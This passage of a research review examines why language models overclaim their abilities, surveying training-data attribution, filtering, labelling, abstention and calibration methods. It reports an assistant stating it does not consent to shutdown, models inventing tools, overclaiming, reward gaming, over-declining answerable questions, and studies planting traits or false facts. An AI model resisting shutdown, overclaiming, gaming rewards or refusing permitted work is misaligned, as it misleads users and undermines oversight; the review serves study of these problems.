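Unlike the other causes, missing information explains only why a model has to guess, not what it guesses. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* compared GPT-4o in ChatGPT's web interface with a supposedly identical model accessed through the API. When asked which version of Claude it was, the web model replied that it was ChatGPT, while the API model often gave confused answers. If the two were the same model, they had the same training, so the difference must have come from the information they were given.

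A model with no information about its tools and no bias would sometimes claim too much and sometimes too little. If nearly all of a model's mistakes are overclaims, something besides missing information must be biasing its claims, and hype could be part of the cause. If the overclaims disappear once the system prompt lists the tools, that shows only that the list overrides the model's earlier assumptions, and hype may still have caused the overclaims.

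### Counting phrases and matching text

Predictions like these are indirect, so tracing a claim back to the training text that led to it would be better. The three main ways to try this all require access to the training data.

The simplest method is to count phrases. Šekrst used infini-gram, a search engine that sorts the positions in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows them, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary, even among trillions of tokens. Counting can show that a phrase is rare in the data for one stage of training and common in the data for another, as Šekrst found for stock denials of consciousness. Šekrst had to estimate the size of the example dialogues, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters.

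If a phrase never occurs in a corpus, a model can't have copied it from there word for word, but it could have learned the same idea from other wordings. Counts alone also can't show that a common phrase had any effect. Counts of capability claims are especially hard to interpret because "I can search the web" may come from a person, a chatbot or an advertisement. A useful count would have to record who is speaking, and nobody seems to have made one.

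Matching starts from a model's answer instead of a phrase the researcher has thought of. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an answer from an OLMo model with all of its training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every passage of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data, taking the longest match and stopping at the end of a sentence.
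2. It keeps the passages made of the rarest words, up to a number equal to 5% of the answer's length in tokens. A typical answer of 458 tokens gives at most 23.
3. For each passage, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole conversation, giving rare words more weight.

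The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the relevance of the first document at 1.82 on average, and that of the first five at 1.50.

OLMoTrace has traced at least one false statement by a model about itself to the model's training data. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 13B gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, a small overclaim of eight months, since its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August 2023 date in the model's post-training examples, and the developers then removed cutoff dates from the post-training data for the 32B model. The error therefore probably came from a careless detail in the example dialogues, possibly a true statement about another model, rather than from promotional text.

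Even in this case, the match is not proof, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents the tool finds as causes of the answer. A date is also unusually easy to match. If a model learned to say "I can plan your whole trip" from thousands of advertisements that each put it differently, a search for exact wording could miss all of them.

### Influence functions

Influence functions can in principle find a source that shares no words with the claim. They estimate how a model's output would change if its developer removed one training document and trained the model again, without the cost of doing so. In simple form,

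influence of document *d* on statement *s* ≈ g<sub>s</sub> · H⁻¹ g<sub>d</sub>

Here g<sub>d</sub> is a list with one number per parameter, showing how strongly and in which direction training on the document pushes that parameter. g<sub>s</sub> is the same list for the statement. If the two pushes agree, the document made the statement more likely and the score is positive. H describes how quickly the model's errors on its whole training set grow when the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to parameters whose movement would quickly increase those errors.

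In an imaginary model with two parameters, the statement "I can search the web" has the list (2, 1), a product page has (3, 0) and a forum post has (0, 4). Without H, the product page scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the forum post scores 1 × 4 = 4. If errors grow three times as fast along the first parameter, so that H is 3 for the first and 1 for the second, the product page scores 6 / 3 = 2, the forum post still scores 4, and the ranking reverses. In a real model, H has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it, and their results depend on the method they use.

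In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They traced one statement from an early Anthropic assistant that was asked whether it agreed to be shut down. It replied, "I do not consent to being shut down", and added that it enjoyed living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential training passages were mostly science fiction about AIs that behave like living things, and the top one was a scene in which the computer Hal tries to keep its crew from leaving. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about the Church of England in colonial America.

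This is probably the best evidence that text about other AIs can influence what a model says about itself, even when the model doesn't repeat the text. But it bears only indirectly on hype, because the statement was about a wish, not an ability. Grosse and colleagues also ran the calculation on the pretrained model, although the assistant had been through post-training, and they searched only part of the corpus. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) proposed using the method to check whether models' reports about their inner lives come from science fiction. Nobody seems to have used it to check whether capability claims come from advertising.

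Such a study would face two difficulties. First, influence can be spread over so many documents that none ranks highly, which seems likely for thousands of interchangeable product pages. Adding up the scores by type of document might help. Second, the scores depend heavily on word order. For a statement about the first president of an invented republic, a training sentence that put the president's name first scored much lower than one that put it last. A slogan like "Plan anything with Gemini", which names the ability before the AI, might therefore score low on a claim that begins with "I can", whatever its real effect in training.

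Sometimes the method simply finds the wrong documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested it by training small models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took the items that only the fully trained model had learned and checked whether the ten most influential sentences for each were among those they had removed:

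| What the model had learned | Best share of the top ten that were direct examples |
|---|---|
| Phrases such as "there are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Matching "himself" or "herself" to a person | 30% |
| Facts, two corpora | 35% and 26% |

Most of the other sentences were more loosely relevant. In the Wikipedia model, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact like "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two places. By analogy, the top documents for "Claude can write code" could well be pages that mention Claude or code but contain no claim about what Claude can do.

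Sindlinger and colleagues got these results by subtracting a sentence's influence on a wrong version of the statement from its influence on the right one. For some of the grammatical patterns, the method was much less useful without this step. A study of hype should probably do the same and look for documents that favour "I can search the web" over "I can't search the web". *Concept Influence* (2026) instead scores documents against a pattern of internal activity that represents a trait. A study of hype could use boastfulness as the trait, if researchers can find a pattern for it.

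Researchers disagree about how much to trust influence functions. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), plain word matching does better than methods of this kind on some benchmarks and worse on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the training data. A high score is a good reason to suspect that a document affected a model's claims, but confirming this requires retraining the model on changed data.

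Even retraining can give unclear results. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts it was tested on. A second model was trained without the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, and without many that mentioned only one half. It still got about 60% of those facts right, presumably by using related text or guessing well. A model could likewise still make an inflated claim about its abilities after every page that states the claim directly is removed from its training data.

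### A controlled experiment

The following design is an illustration, not a study that anyone has run. Researchers would take one base model and continue its pretraining in five versions, which experimenters call arms. All five would get the same ordinary web text, and in four of them, 1% of the tokens would come from added documents:

- **AI hype:** product pages, launch posts and enthusiasts' tutorials.
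- **Sober AI text:** the same facts about the same products in neutral prose.
- **Other hype:** equally enthusiastic text about cars, kitchen equipment and holidays.
- **Sceptical AI text:** articles about what AI can't do.
- **Nothing added:** only the ordinary web text.

The most important comparison is between AI hype and the sober text, because both contain the same information. If both increase overclaiming equally, the cause is the information about AI, not the exaggeration. If hype about kitchen equipment increases overclaiming as much as hype about AI does, the model has learned a confident tone. The sceptical text would show whether models can also be trained to underclaim.

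The sober version can be hard to write. *Hype or not?* (2025), a study of promotional language in biomedical research, treats an adjective as potential hype if it expresses a positive judgment and a writer could remove or replace it without losing meaning. By that rule, "our revolutionary assistant summarises long reports" becomes "our assistant summarises long reports". But "Build anything" has no adjective to remove and hardly any facts to keep. And if the sober version adds a condition, such as "when it has access to your email", the two arms contain different information. Missing conditions may be a large part of how advertising misleads a model, so they are worth testing in a separate arm.

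All the models would then go through identical post-training. The researchers would test them before and after post-training on abilities, tools and knowledge, with and without a list of tools in the system prompt. They would also have to measure what each model can do, because a model that became slightly worse at its tasks would overclaim more often even if its claims had not changed. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, for example, adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered average scores on standard benchmarks by up to 4 percentage points.

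Suppose that the model with nothing added overclaims on 10% of prompts, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 13%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). The standard formula gives the number of prompts for each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / (0.13 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,770

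The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% power. Detecting a rise to 20% would take only about 200 prompts, and a rise to 11% about 14,700. The researchers would need 1,770 prompts for each kind of claim they want to analyse separately, or about 2,360 each if they made three comparisons and tightened the significance level to account for them.

The prompts also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of one question tend to get similar answers, so 177 questions in ten versions each provide far less information than 1,770 different questions. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.5, they would provide about as much as 320 different questions. Some existing work on capability claims has this weakness. Lee's 13,600 sessions, for instance, all came from 17 scenes.

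Using more prompts measures one pair of trained models more precisely, but it can't remove the variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models because the order of the documents and other details are random. If overclaim rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, two models with identical training data would differ by 3 points or more about 29% of the time. A single run of each arm could therefore easily show an "effect" of hype that was only chance. Detecting a real 3-point difference would take about eight runs per arm. Nobody knows the true spread for capability claims, so the researchers would have to measure it first.

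*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) examined how the kind of training text affects a model's resemblance to brain activity. It trained five models on each corpus and corrected for making twelve comparisons.

The cost doesn't seem prohibitive. Tice and colleagues spent roughly $35,000 per model to train on 550 billion tokens, so continuing training for 50 billion tokens would cost around $3,200 at the same rate. Forty such runs, eight for each arm, would cost about $130,000, not counting post-training and testing.

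For that price, the experiment would test only hype added late in training. Documents about misbehaving AI had opposite effects on the finished assistant depending on whether they were added late or throughout training, and the same could be true of hype. Checking this would require pretraining each model from scratch, which would cost about $1.4 million for forty models.

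## Changing the training data

A developer who suspects that hype inflates a model's claims about its abilities could remove the hype from the training data, label it, add accurate documents to outweigh it, or screen the data for examples likely to make the model overconfident. Researchers have tried all four, but mostly to change other things, such as benchmark scores or moral choices. Nobody seems to have tried any of them and then counted the model's claims about its abilities. In the closest experiments, researchers planted overconfident answers in post-training data or traced a model's stated confidence back to training documents.

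### Removing hype

The simplest filter is a blocklist of words and phrases. Tice and colleagues used one, and their filtered model lost very little general ability, averaging 48% on seven benchmarks after post-training, compared with 49% for the model trained on unfiltered text. But a blocklist can't distinguish hype from a careful review, because both mention the same products.

A trained classifier might do better. Developers could adapt the method behind the FineWeb-Edu filter, which Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond URLs*. Llama 3 70B scored 410,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much simpler model learned to predict the scores. For a hype classifier, the large model would score exaggeration instead. However, it would need accurate information about what each product could do, and in practice it would probably score tone. The classifier would then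 pass soberly worded exaggeration and might reject accurate tutorials written with enthusiasm.

Even a good classifier removes a lot of sound text when hype is rare. The table gives made-up results for one classifier at three settings, applied to a corpus of a million documents, of which 10,000 (1%) are hype. Recall is the share of the hype that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of the removed documents that are hype.

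| Setting | Recall | Share of sound documents flagged | Hype removed | Sound documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Moderate | 70% | 1% | 7,000 | 9,900 | 41% |
| Cautious | 50% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |

At the aggressive setting, the developer throws away 5.5 sound documents for every piece of hype, while the cautious setting leaves half of the hype in.

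Losing 5% of the sound documents could do harm because the mistakes would fall mostly on other writing about AI, which resembles hype. Suppose that 90,000 of the million documents concern AI, including the 10,000 that are hype. If all 49,500 mistakes fell on the other 80,000, the corpus would lose 62% of its sound writing about AI. Running the classifier only on pages about AI would help. With the same 5% error rate, it would remove 4,000 sound documents, and its precision would rise to 69%. The real error rate on those pages would probably be higher, though, since sound writing about AI is the hardest to tell apart from hype.

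Deleting only the words associated with a trait would save more text, but it doesn't suit a broad trait like overconfidence. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted five traits in a Llama 3.1 8B model, one at a time. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in the example dialogues to show the trait, and replaced 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which the preferred answer showed it. The model learned all five traits, including overconfidence. Filtering out individual tokens associated with a trait was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence than for a habit of bringing up goblins, which depends on a few specific words.

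Removing all writing about AI would avoid these sorting problems but could leave a model without information about what it is. Such a model would first learn about AI assistants in post-training, and would have to fill any gaps with what it had learned about human assistants, who can use laptops and call a manager. The filtering would also remove articles that explain how chatbots fail. Tice and colleagues tried to preserve basic knowledge about AI in their filtered model, but they still think it probably lacked knowledge of considerations that matter in high-stakes situations.

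The filtered model nevertheless made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered one, so some ignorance did no harm on that test. Ignorance could do more harm to the accuracy of capability claims, because a model can use general moral rules to choose the honest option in a scenario, but it can't use them to work out whether it can open a link.

### Labelling documents by source or quality

Labelling keeps the hype in the corpus but marks it, so that the model can learn to treat it differently. The usual method is metadata conditioning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) introduced a version in which each document begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain documents, so that the finished model also works without labels. At least one large open model, described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), was pretrained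 on documents that began with their content type, language, domain and source.

Labeling pages takes little extra work, because a crawler already records the address of every page, and labels can make training more efficient. Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that 60 billion tokens with either web addresses or fine-grained quality scores added worked as well as 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. Rounding the quality scores to three levels removed the benefit, as did sorting pages into 576 fixed combinations of topic and format. An earlier study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), had found that only web addresses helped, but it tested only coarse versions of the other labels.

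A coarse label such as "product page" could still help control hype. Fan and colleagues note that the earlier study found topic and format labels better than web addresses for steering what a model writes. *MAPLE* (2026) likewise found that labels for a document's origin helped one model keep the language of several regions apart. A model trained with a "product page" label might therefore learn to write like an advertisement mainly when given that label.

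Labels can also affect how much a model learns from good sources. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies mixed with junk text. When seven eighths of the tokens were junk, the models could store only about a twentieth as much useful information as they could without it. Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography raised this to about half, although the training data included no explanation of the token. But the junk was useless rather than misleading, so this doesn't show that a label protects a model from false claims.

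Krasheninnikov and colleagues directly tested how a model learns from misleading text. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions linking made-up aliases to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with one string always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and definitions with the other never did. When the researchers then trained the model on new definitions without any questions, it made more use of those that began with the string that had marked reliable definitions.

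The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it was larger in bigger models. Oddly, when the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did best on definitions that began with a string it had never seen, better even than on those with the reliable string. They could not explain this. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable string more than it learned to favor the reliable one, but that wouldn't explain why it did best with an unfamiliar string.

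These models learned which source to trust because the training data contained clear evidence of which was reliable, as in the TechNews experiment by Berglund and colleagues. Labeling product pages may do little unless the corpus also shows that claims on those pages are often exaggerated. A developer could add that evidence, for example by pairing launch posts with independent tests of the same products.

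Without such training, models seem to give little weight to a source's reliability. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models claims credited to various sources and measured how much they changed their answers. The size of the change had almost no correlation with the source's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). Bigger and newer models were no better at distinguishing between sources. The study put the claims in prompts rather than training data, but the result suggests that labeling promotional text with a famous company's name may not lead models to discount it.

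Labels can also keep a model from mentioning a claim that it still believes. Slocum and colleagues put a marker in front of every document they used to implant a false fact and mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text. These two steps mostly stopped the model from bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations, which it tended to do otherwise, but it still believed the fact. Labelling hype could similarly produce an assistant that doesn't sound like an advertisement but still overestimates itself.

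Finally, training with labels can make a model worse at handling short prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages, that models trained with labels did better when a prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was, but worse when it wasn't. A question about a model's abilities, such as "Can you search the web?", may be too short to reveal this.

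### Adding accurate documents

A developer could add documents that accurately describe what AI systems, or the model itself, can and cannot do, instead of trying to find every exaggeration. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about well-behaved AI changed the models' choices far more than removing text about AI did. Doing both worked about as well as only adding documents. If the same holds for capability claims, a developer could skip the filtering.

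The developer could generate thousands of accurate articles, manuals, reviews and transcripts about the model, following the procedure that Slocum and colleagues used to train models on false facts. They found that models applied a fact more widely after training on diverse documents than after training on paraphrases of one account, so repeating a product's technical documentation would probably not be enough.

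The documents would also need to show an assistant recognising its limits. In many of Tice and colleagues' documents, an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it. The equivalent here might be a story in which a user asks an assistant to email their landlord, and the assistant notices that it has no email tool, says so and offers to draft the email instead.

A developer who writes the documents before training can't know what the finished model will be able to do. Adding them late would partly solve this, because the developer could test a nearly finished base model, write documents about the results and add them at the end. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI only in the final billion tokens before post-training, the finished assistant made bad choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% when such documents were included throughout. The late version needed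 about a tenth as many documents and reduced average benchmark scores by about 2 percentage points instead of 4. Post-training would then change the model's abilities again, so the documents would need another round of testing and correction.

Tools are a harder problem, because the same model may have a web browser in one app and not in another. A document that says the model can browse the web, or that it can't, would be wrong for some apps. The documents would have to state the condition, such as "this model can read web pages when its instructions list a browsing tool", and each app would have to include that list in the instructions. Nobody seems to have tested whether models reliably learn such conditions from documents.

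Training a model on statements that it doesn't believe may also be risky. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more obviously wrong the answers were, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, much like the models trained on insecure code. For mathematics, the rate rose from 4% with mildly wrong answers to more than 60% with the most absurd ones.

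In another experiment, the team taught the model false outcomes of 12 recent events, one at a time. They generated the training answers either by telling the model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false, or by first giving it a coherent story in which the outcome was true. They removed these instructions before training. Training on the story-based answers caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Misalignment was highest when the trained model asserted the false outcome while its internal activity still favoured the true one.

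True statements could cause the same trouble if they contradict what a model has learned. A model that has read years' worth of web pages saying that chatbots can't do mathematics might learn to say that it can without believing it. If so, training on documents that explain how an ability works should be safer than drilling the model on one sentence. This is a guess, because the team trained on questions and answers and did not test synthetic documents.

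### Screening examples before training

Screening uses a model's internal activity to predict which training examples will strengthen a trait. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for answers that show a trait, such as overconfidence, and subtract the average for answers that don't. In 2025, Chen and colleagues called the resulting direction a persona vector. They found a strong correlation between how far training moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then shows the trait, and they proposed using these vectors to check data before training.

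*Concept Influence* gives their score for a training example as

score = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

Here *v* is the trait's direction, *x* is the question, *y* is the answer in the training data, *y*′ is the answer the model would give before training, and *a* is the activations. The subtraction matters because a model learns little from an answer it would have given anyway. Suppose a boastful training answer measures 5 along the overconfidence direction. The score is only 1 if the model's own answer measures 4, but it is 4 if the model's own answer measures 1, and training on the example should then make the model noticeably more boastful.

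Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. A version that leaves out the model's own answer took 57 seconds. At that rate, scoring the 2.15 million example dialogues that Tice and colleagues used in post-training would take about 34 hours, compared with 29 days for influence functions. Even the faster version would take almost two years to score a billion web pages on the same hardware, so screening is much more practical for post-training data than for a whole web crawl.

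On real data, the lower-compute version worked very well for harmfulness. Training a base model on a public collection of conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the lower-compute version ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a harmfulness score of 0.8. The method was much less dependable when the training examples looked nothing like the behaviour of interest. For example, training on incorrect solutions to mathematics problems can also make a model more harmful, and the lower-compute version sometimes failed completely to identify which solutions were responsible.

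Later work has extended screening to other traits. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes measuring the data from every stage of training against a direction for sycophancy. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features of a model's internal activity and predicted which groups a set of preference pairs would strengthen. Their predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what changed after training, but only 58% when they predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt. The lower figure matters here because capability claims depend so much on the situation.

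Villegas-Suarez and colleagues included overconfidence among the eight traits they measured. The more wrong the training answers were, the higher both the answers and the models trained on them scored for overconfidence. This suggests that confident errors about cooking or sports could make a model more overconfident even if the training text never mentions AI. But the team measured overconfidence only through the model's activations and did not count overconfident statements.

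They also found a limit to screening. Both sets of false answers about recent events scored higher than true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, with the largest difference for hallucination. The two sets scored about the same, although one caused more misalignment. The method seems to have detected that the answers were false but not how much harm they would do. Presumably it can detect a falsehood only if the model has already learned the facts, and a model won't have learned enough about a new product to detect exaggeration in its launch post.

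It is also unclear which text a developer should look for. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) had models answer factual questions and then state the probability that they were right. For each question, they retrieved training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and others that shared words with the request for a probability. They compared the two groups' influence using a simplified relative of influence functions. In OLMo 2 13B, the documents that matched the request had more influence in about 56% of comparisons, even though they usually had nothing to do with the question. In the smaller OLMo 2 7B, the figure was 41%.

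Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. The evidence is fairly weak. Their results barely changed when they left the model's stated probability out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the method measures something other than the stated probability. If their conclusion is right, though, some of the text that shapes a model's confidence has nothing to do with AI, and a filter for AI hype would not remove it.

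## Changing post-training and deployment instructions

A developer can also correct a model's capability claims after pretraining, without identifying the text that inflated them. Most tests of these methods covered factual questions or tool calls, so we know less about how well they work on a model's forecasts of its own performance on long tasks.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer has to find out what a particular model knows before training it to say "I don't know". *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a common method called R-tuning. The developer asks the model questions with known answers and then turns them into training examples. The target answer is "I don't know" for questions the model got wrong and the correct answer for the rest.

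Testing a model once per question is unreliable, because models generate words partly at random and can guess correctly. Sampling several answers is safer. Suppose a model answers each question ten times and the developer sets the cutoff at five correct answers. A question with nine correct answers keeps its answer, and one with two becomes an "I don't know" example. But so does one with four, which trains the model to withhold an answer it often gets right. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) instead builds the training examples from the model's internal beliefs, to reduce both unnecessary refusals and invented answers.

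The labels are accurate only for the model that produced them. If a developer reused a small model's "I don't know" examples to train a larger one, the larger model would learn to answer "I don't know" to questions it could answer correctly.

Later training can also undo the effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites findings that abstention training carries over poorly to new subjects and that further fine-tuning can erode it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining. The order of training matters too. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models that learned to refuse harmful requests first and to admit ignorance second lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy, while models trained in the reverse order kept both.

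### When a model withholds what it knows

Abstention training can easily make models abstain too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) used 1,000 questions, some of which had no answer, to test two models trained with a method called Trust-Align. The table compares them with the same models before that training. The attempt rates before training are calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on those attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions |
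|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before | 35.7% | 98% | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| 3B, after | 89.3% | 43.6% | 52.2% | 22.7% |
| 7B, before | 57.0% | 96% | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| 7B, after | 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.4% | 24.5% |

After training, the models declined more than half of the answerable questions, but their accuracy on the rest hardly changed. That accuracy should have risen if they had mostly declined questions they would have got wrong. They seem to have declined these questions about as often when they would have got them right. The models trained on "incapable" replies became more hesitant in the same indiscriminate way.

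An evaluator therefore needs to measure both errors. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts questions into those the original model answered correctly (known) and those it didn't (unknown), then checks how the retrained model handles each group. Take three imaginary models with 60 known and 40 unknown questions, and assume that they get every known question they attempt right and every unknown one wrong:

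| Model | Unknown questions answered | Known questions withheld | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | Score if it costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 (90%) | 3 (5%) | 57 − 36 = 21 | 57 − 108 = −51 |
| Timid | 8 (20%) | 36 (60%) | 24 − 8 = 16 | 24 − 24 = 0 |
| Discerning | 8 (20%) | 6 (10%) | 54 − 8 = 46 | 54 − 24 = 30 |

A test that counted only wrong answers would give the timid and discerning models the same score. Whether the timid model improves on the original depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is greater in a hospital than in a pub quiz.

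Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid overly cautious models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing".

### Rewarding honest probabilities

A model doesn't have to choose between answering and abstaining if it can state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

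reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated probability of being correct. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A correct answer stated with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

If the answer's true chance of being correct is *p*, the expected reward is

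*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model chooses *q*, and the last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores highest by stating the true probability. If that probability is 40%, the average score is 0.16 for stating 40%, 0 for stating 80%, and −0.2 for stating 100%. An honest model's average score is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model still benefits from finding the answer most likely to be right.

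Not every scoring rule has this second property. A model could try to game the reward by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Under the Brier reward, this earns 0, less than the 0.16 for an honest attempt. With a logarithmic penalty instead, the honest attempt would earn about −0.27, so the absurd answer would score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining information from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets of questions about trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Their measure of calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the size of the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Unlike in the calibration gap, overconfidence in one group therefore can't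 cancel underconfidence in another.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

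The calibration reward almost eliminated the error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On new tasks, it removed about half of the base model's error. AUROC also rose, which shows that the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better and had not just fallen across the board.

Rewarding correctness alone made calibration on new tasks worse than in the base model, so this kind of training can add overconfidence unrelated to hype. But the base model was already badly overconfident. Its accuracy was 39.7% and its calibration error was 0.53, so if it was overconfident in every confidence group, its average stated confidence was about 93%. It presumably learned this overconfidence in pretraining, though not necessarily from hype.

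In a separate experiment on mathematics, the calibration reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Adding a short warm-up on 500 written analyses of uncertainty improved calibration further but significantly reduced accuracy on other kinds of questions.

Later papers take the confidence estimate from different sources. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states about its reasoning, while *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) measures how consistent a model's repeated answers are. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that whether such skills are general or task-specific is still an open question. Damani's team tested models on questions with short, checkable answers, which is very different from testing an agent's forecast that it can fix a large program.

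### Training a model on its own record

Models seem to describe themselves mostly by applying a general theory of AI assistants, so a developer might try to replace that theory with facts about the model. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four open models. They measured how often each model answered yes to different kinds of questions, then trained it to predict those rates. A training example contained a list of questions and the prompt "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" The target answer was the model's measured rate.

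They then tested how well each model predicted its own tendency to say yes in 40 categories that the training had left out:

| Model | Correlation with its own behaviour before training | Correlation with its own behaviour after training | Correlation of the new predictions with the old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
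| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that might change it again. Blandfort and Pawar write that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, partly describes the model it used to be. By their figures, that description fits Qwen better, because Qwen's new predictions matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour. Llama's new predictions were closer to its new behaviour.

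The improvement was also narrow. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's predictions and its behaviour rose by 0.41, but about 0.12 of that came from training having made Gemma behave more like other models, and so easier to predict. Predictions of exam accuracy, the evaluation closest to a capability claim, did not consistently improve. Gemma's correlation went from 0.23 to 0.20 and DeepSeek's from −0.13 to −0.28. This is weak evidence against the method, though, because models differ so little in which subjects they do badly on that each had hardly anything specific to itself to learn.

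In another version, Blandfort and Pawar trained models on 30,000 examples to predict a feature of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its ability to predict its general behaviour barely changed (0.18 to 0.19). They hypothesise that a network already contains information about the response it is about to write, so training only has to teach it to report that information. On this account, a model can only memorise its success rate over many tasks, because that rate isn't represented in a single response. If they are right, a developer who wants a model to state accurately how often it can fix a certain kind of bug would have to measure that rate and train the model on it directly.

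### Reducing false claims about tools

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the small Qwen model that hallucinated tools in 90% to 100% of tests after reasoning training. The first was a sentence in the system prompt: "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you." The second was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the preferred answers, the model used the right tool if it was available and acknowledged if it was missing. In the rejected answers, it refused to use the available tool or invented the missing one and its output.

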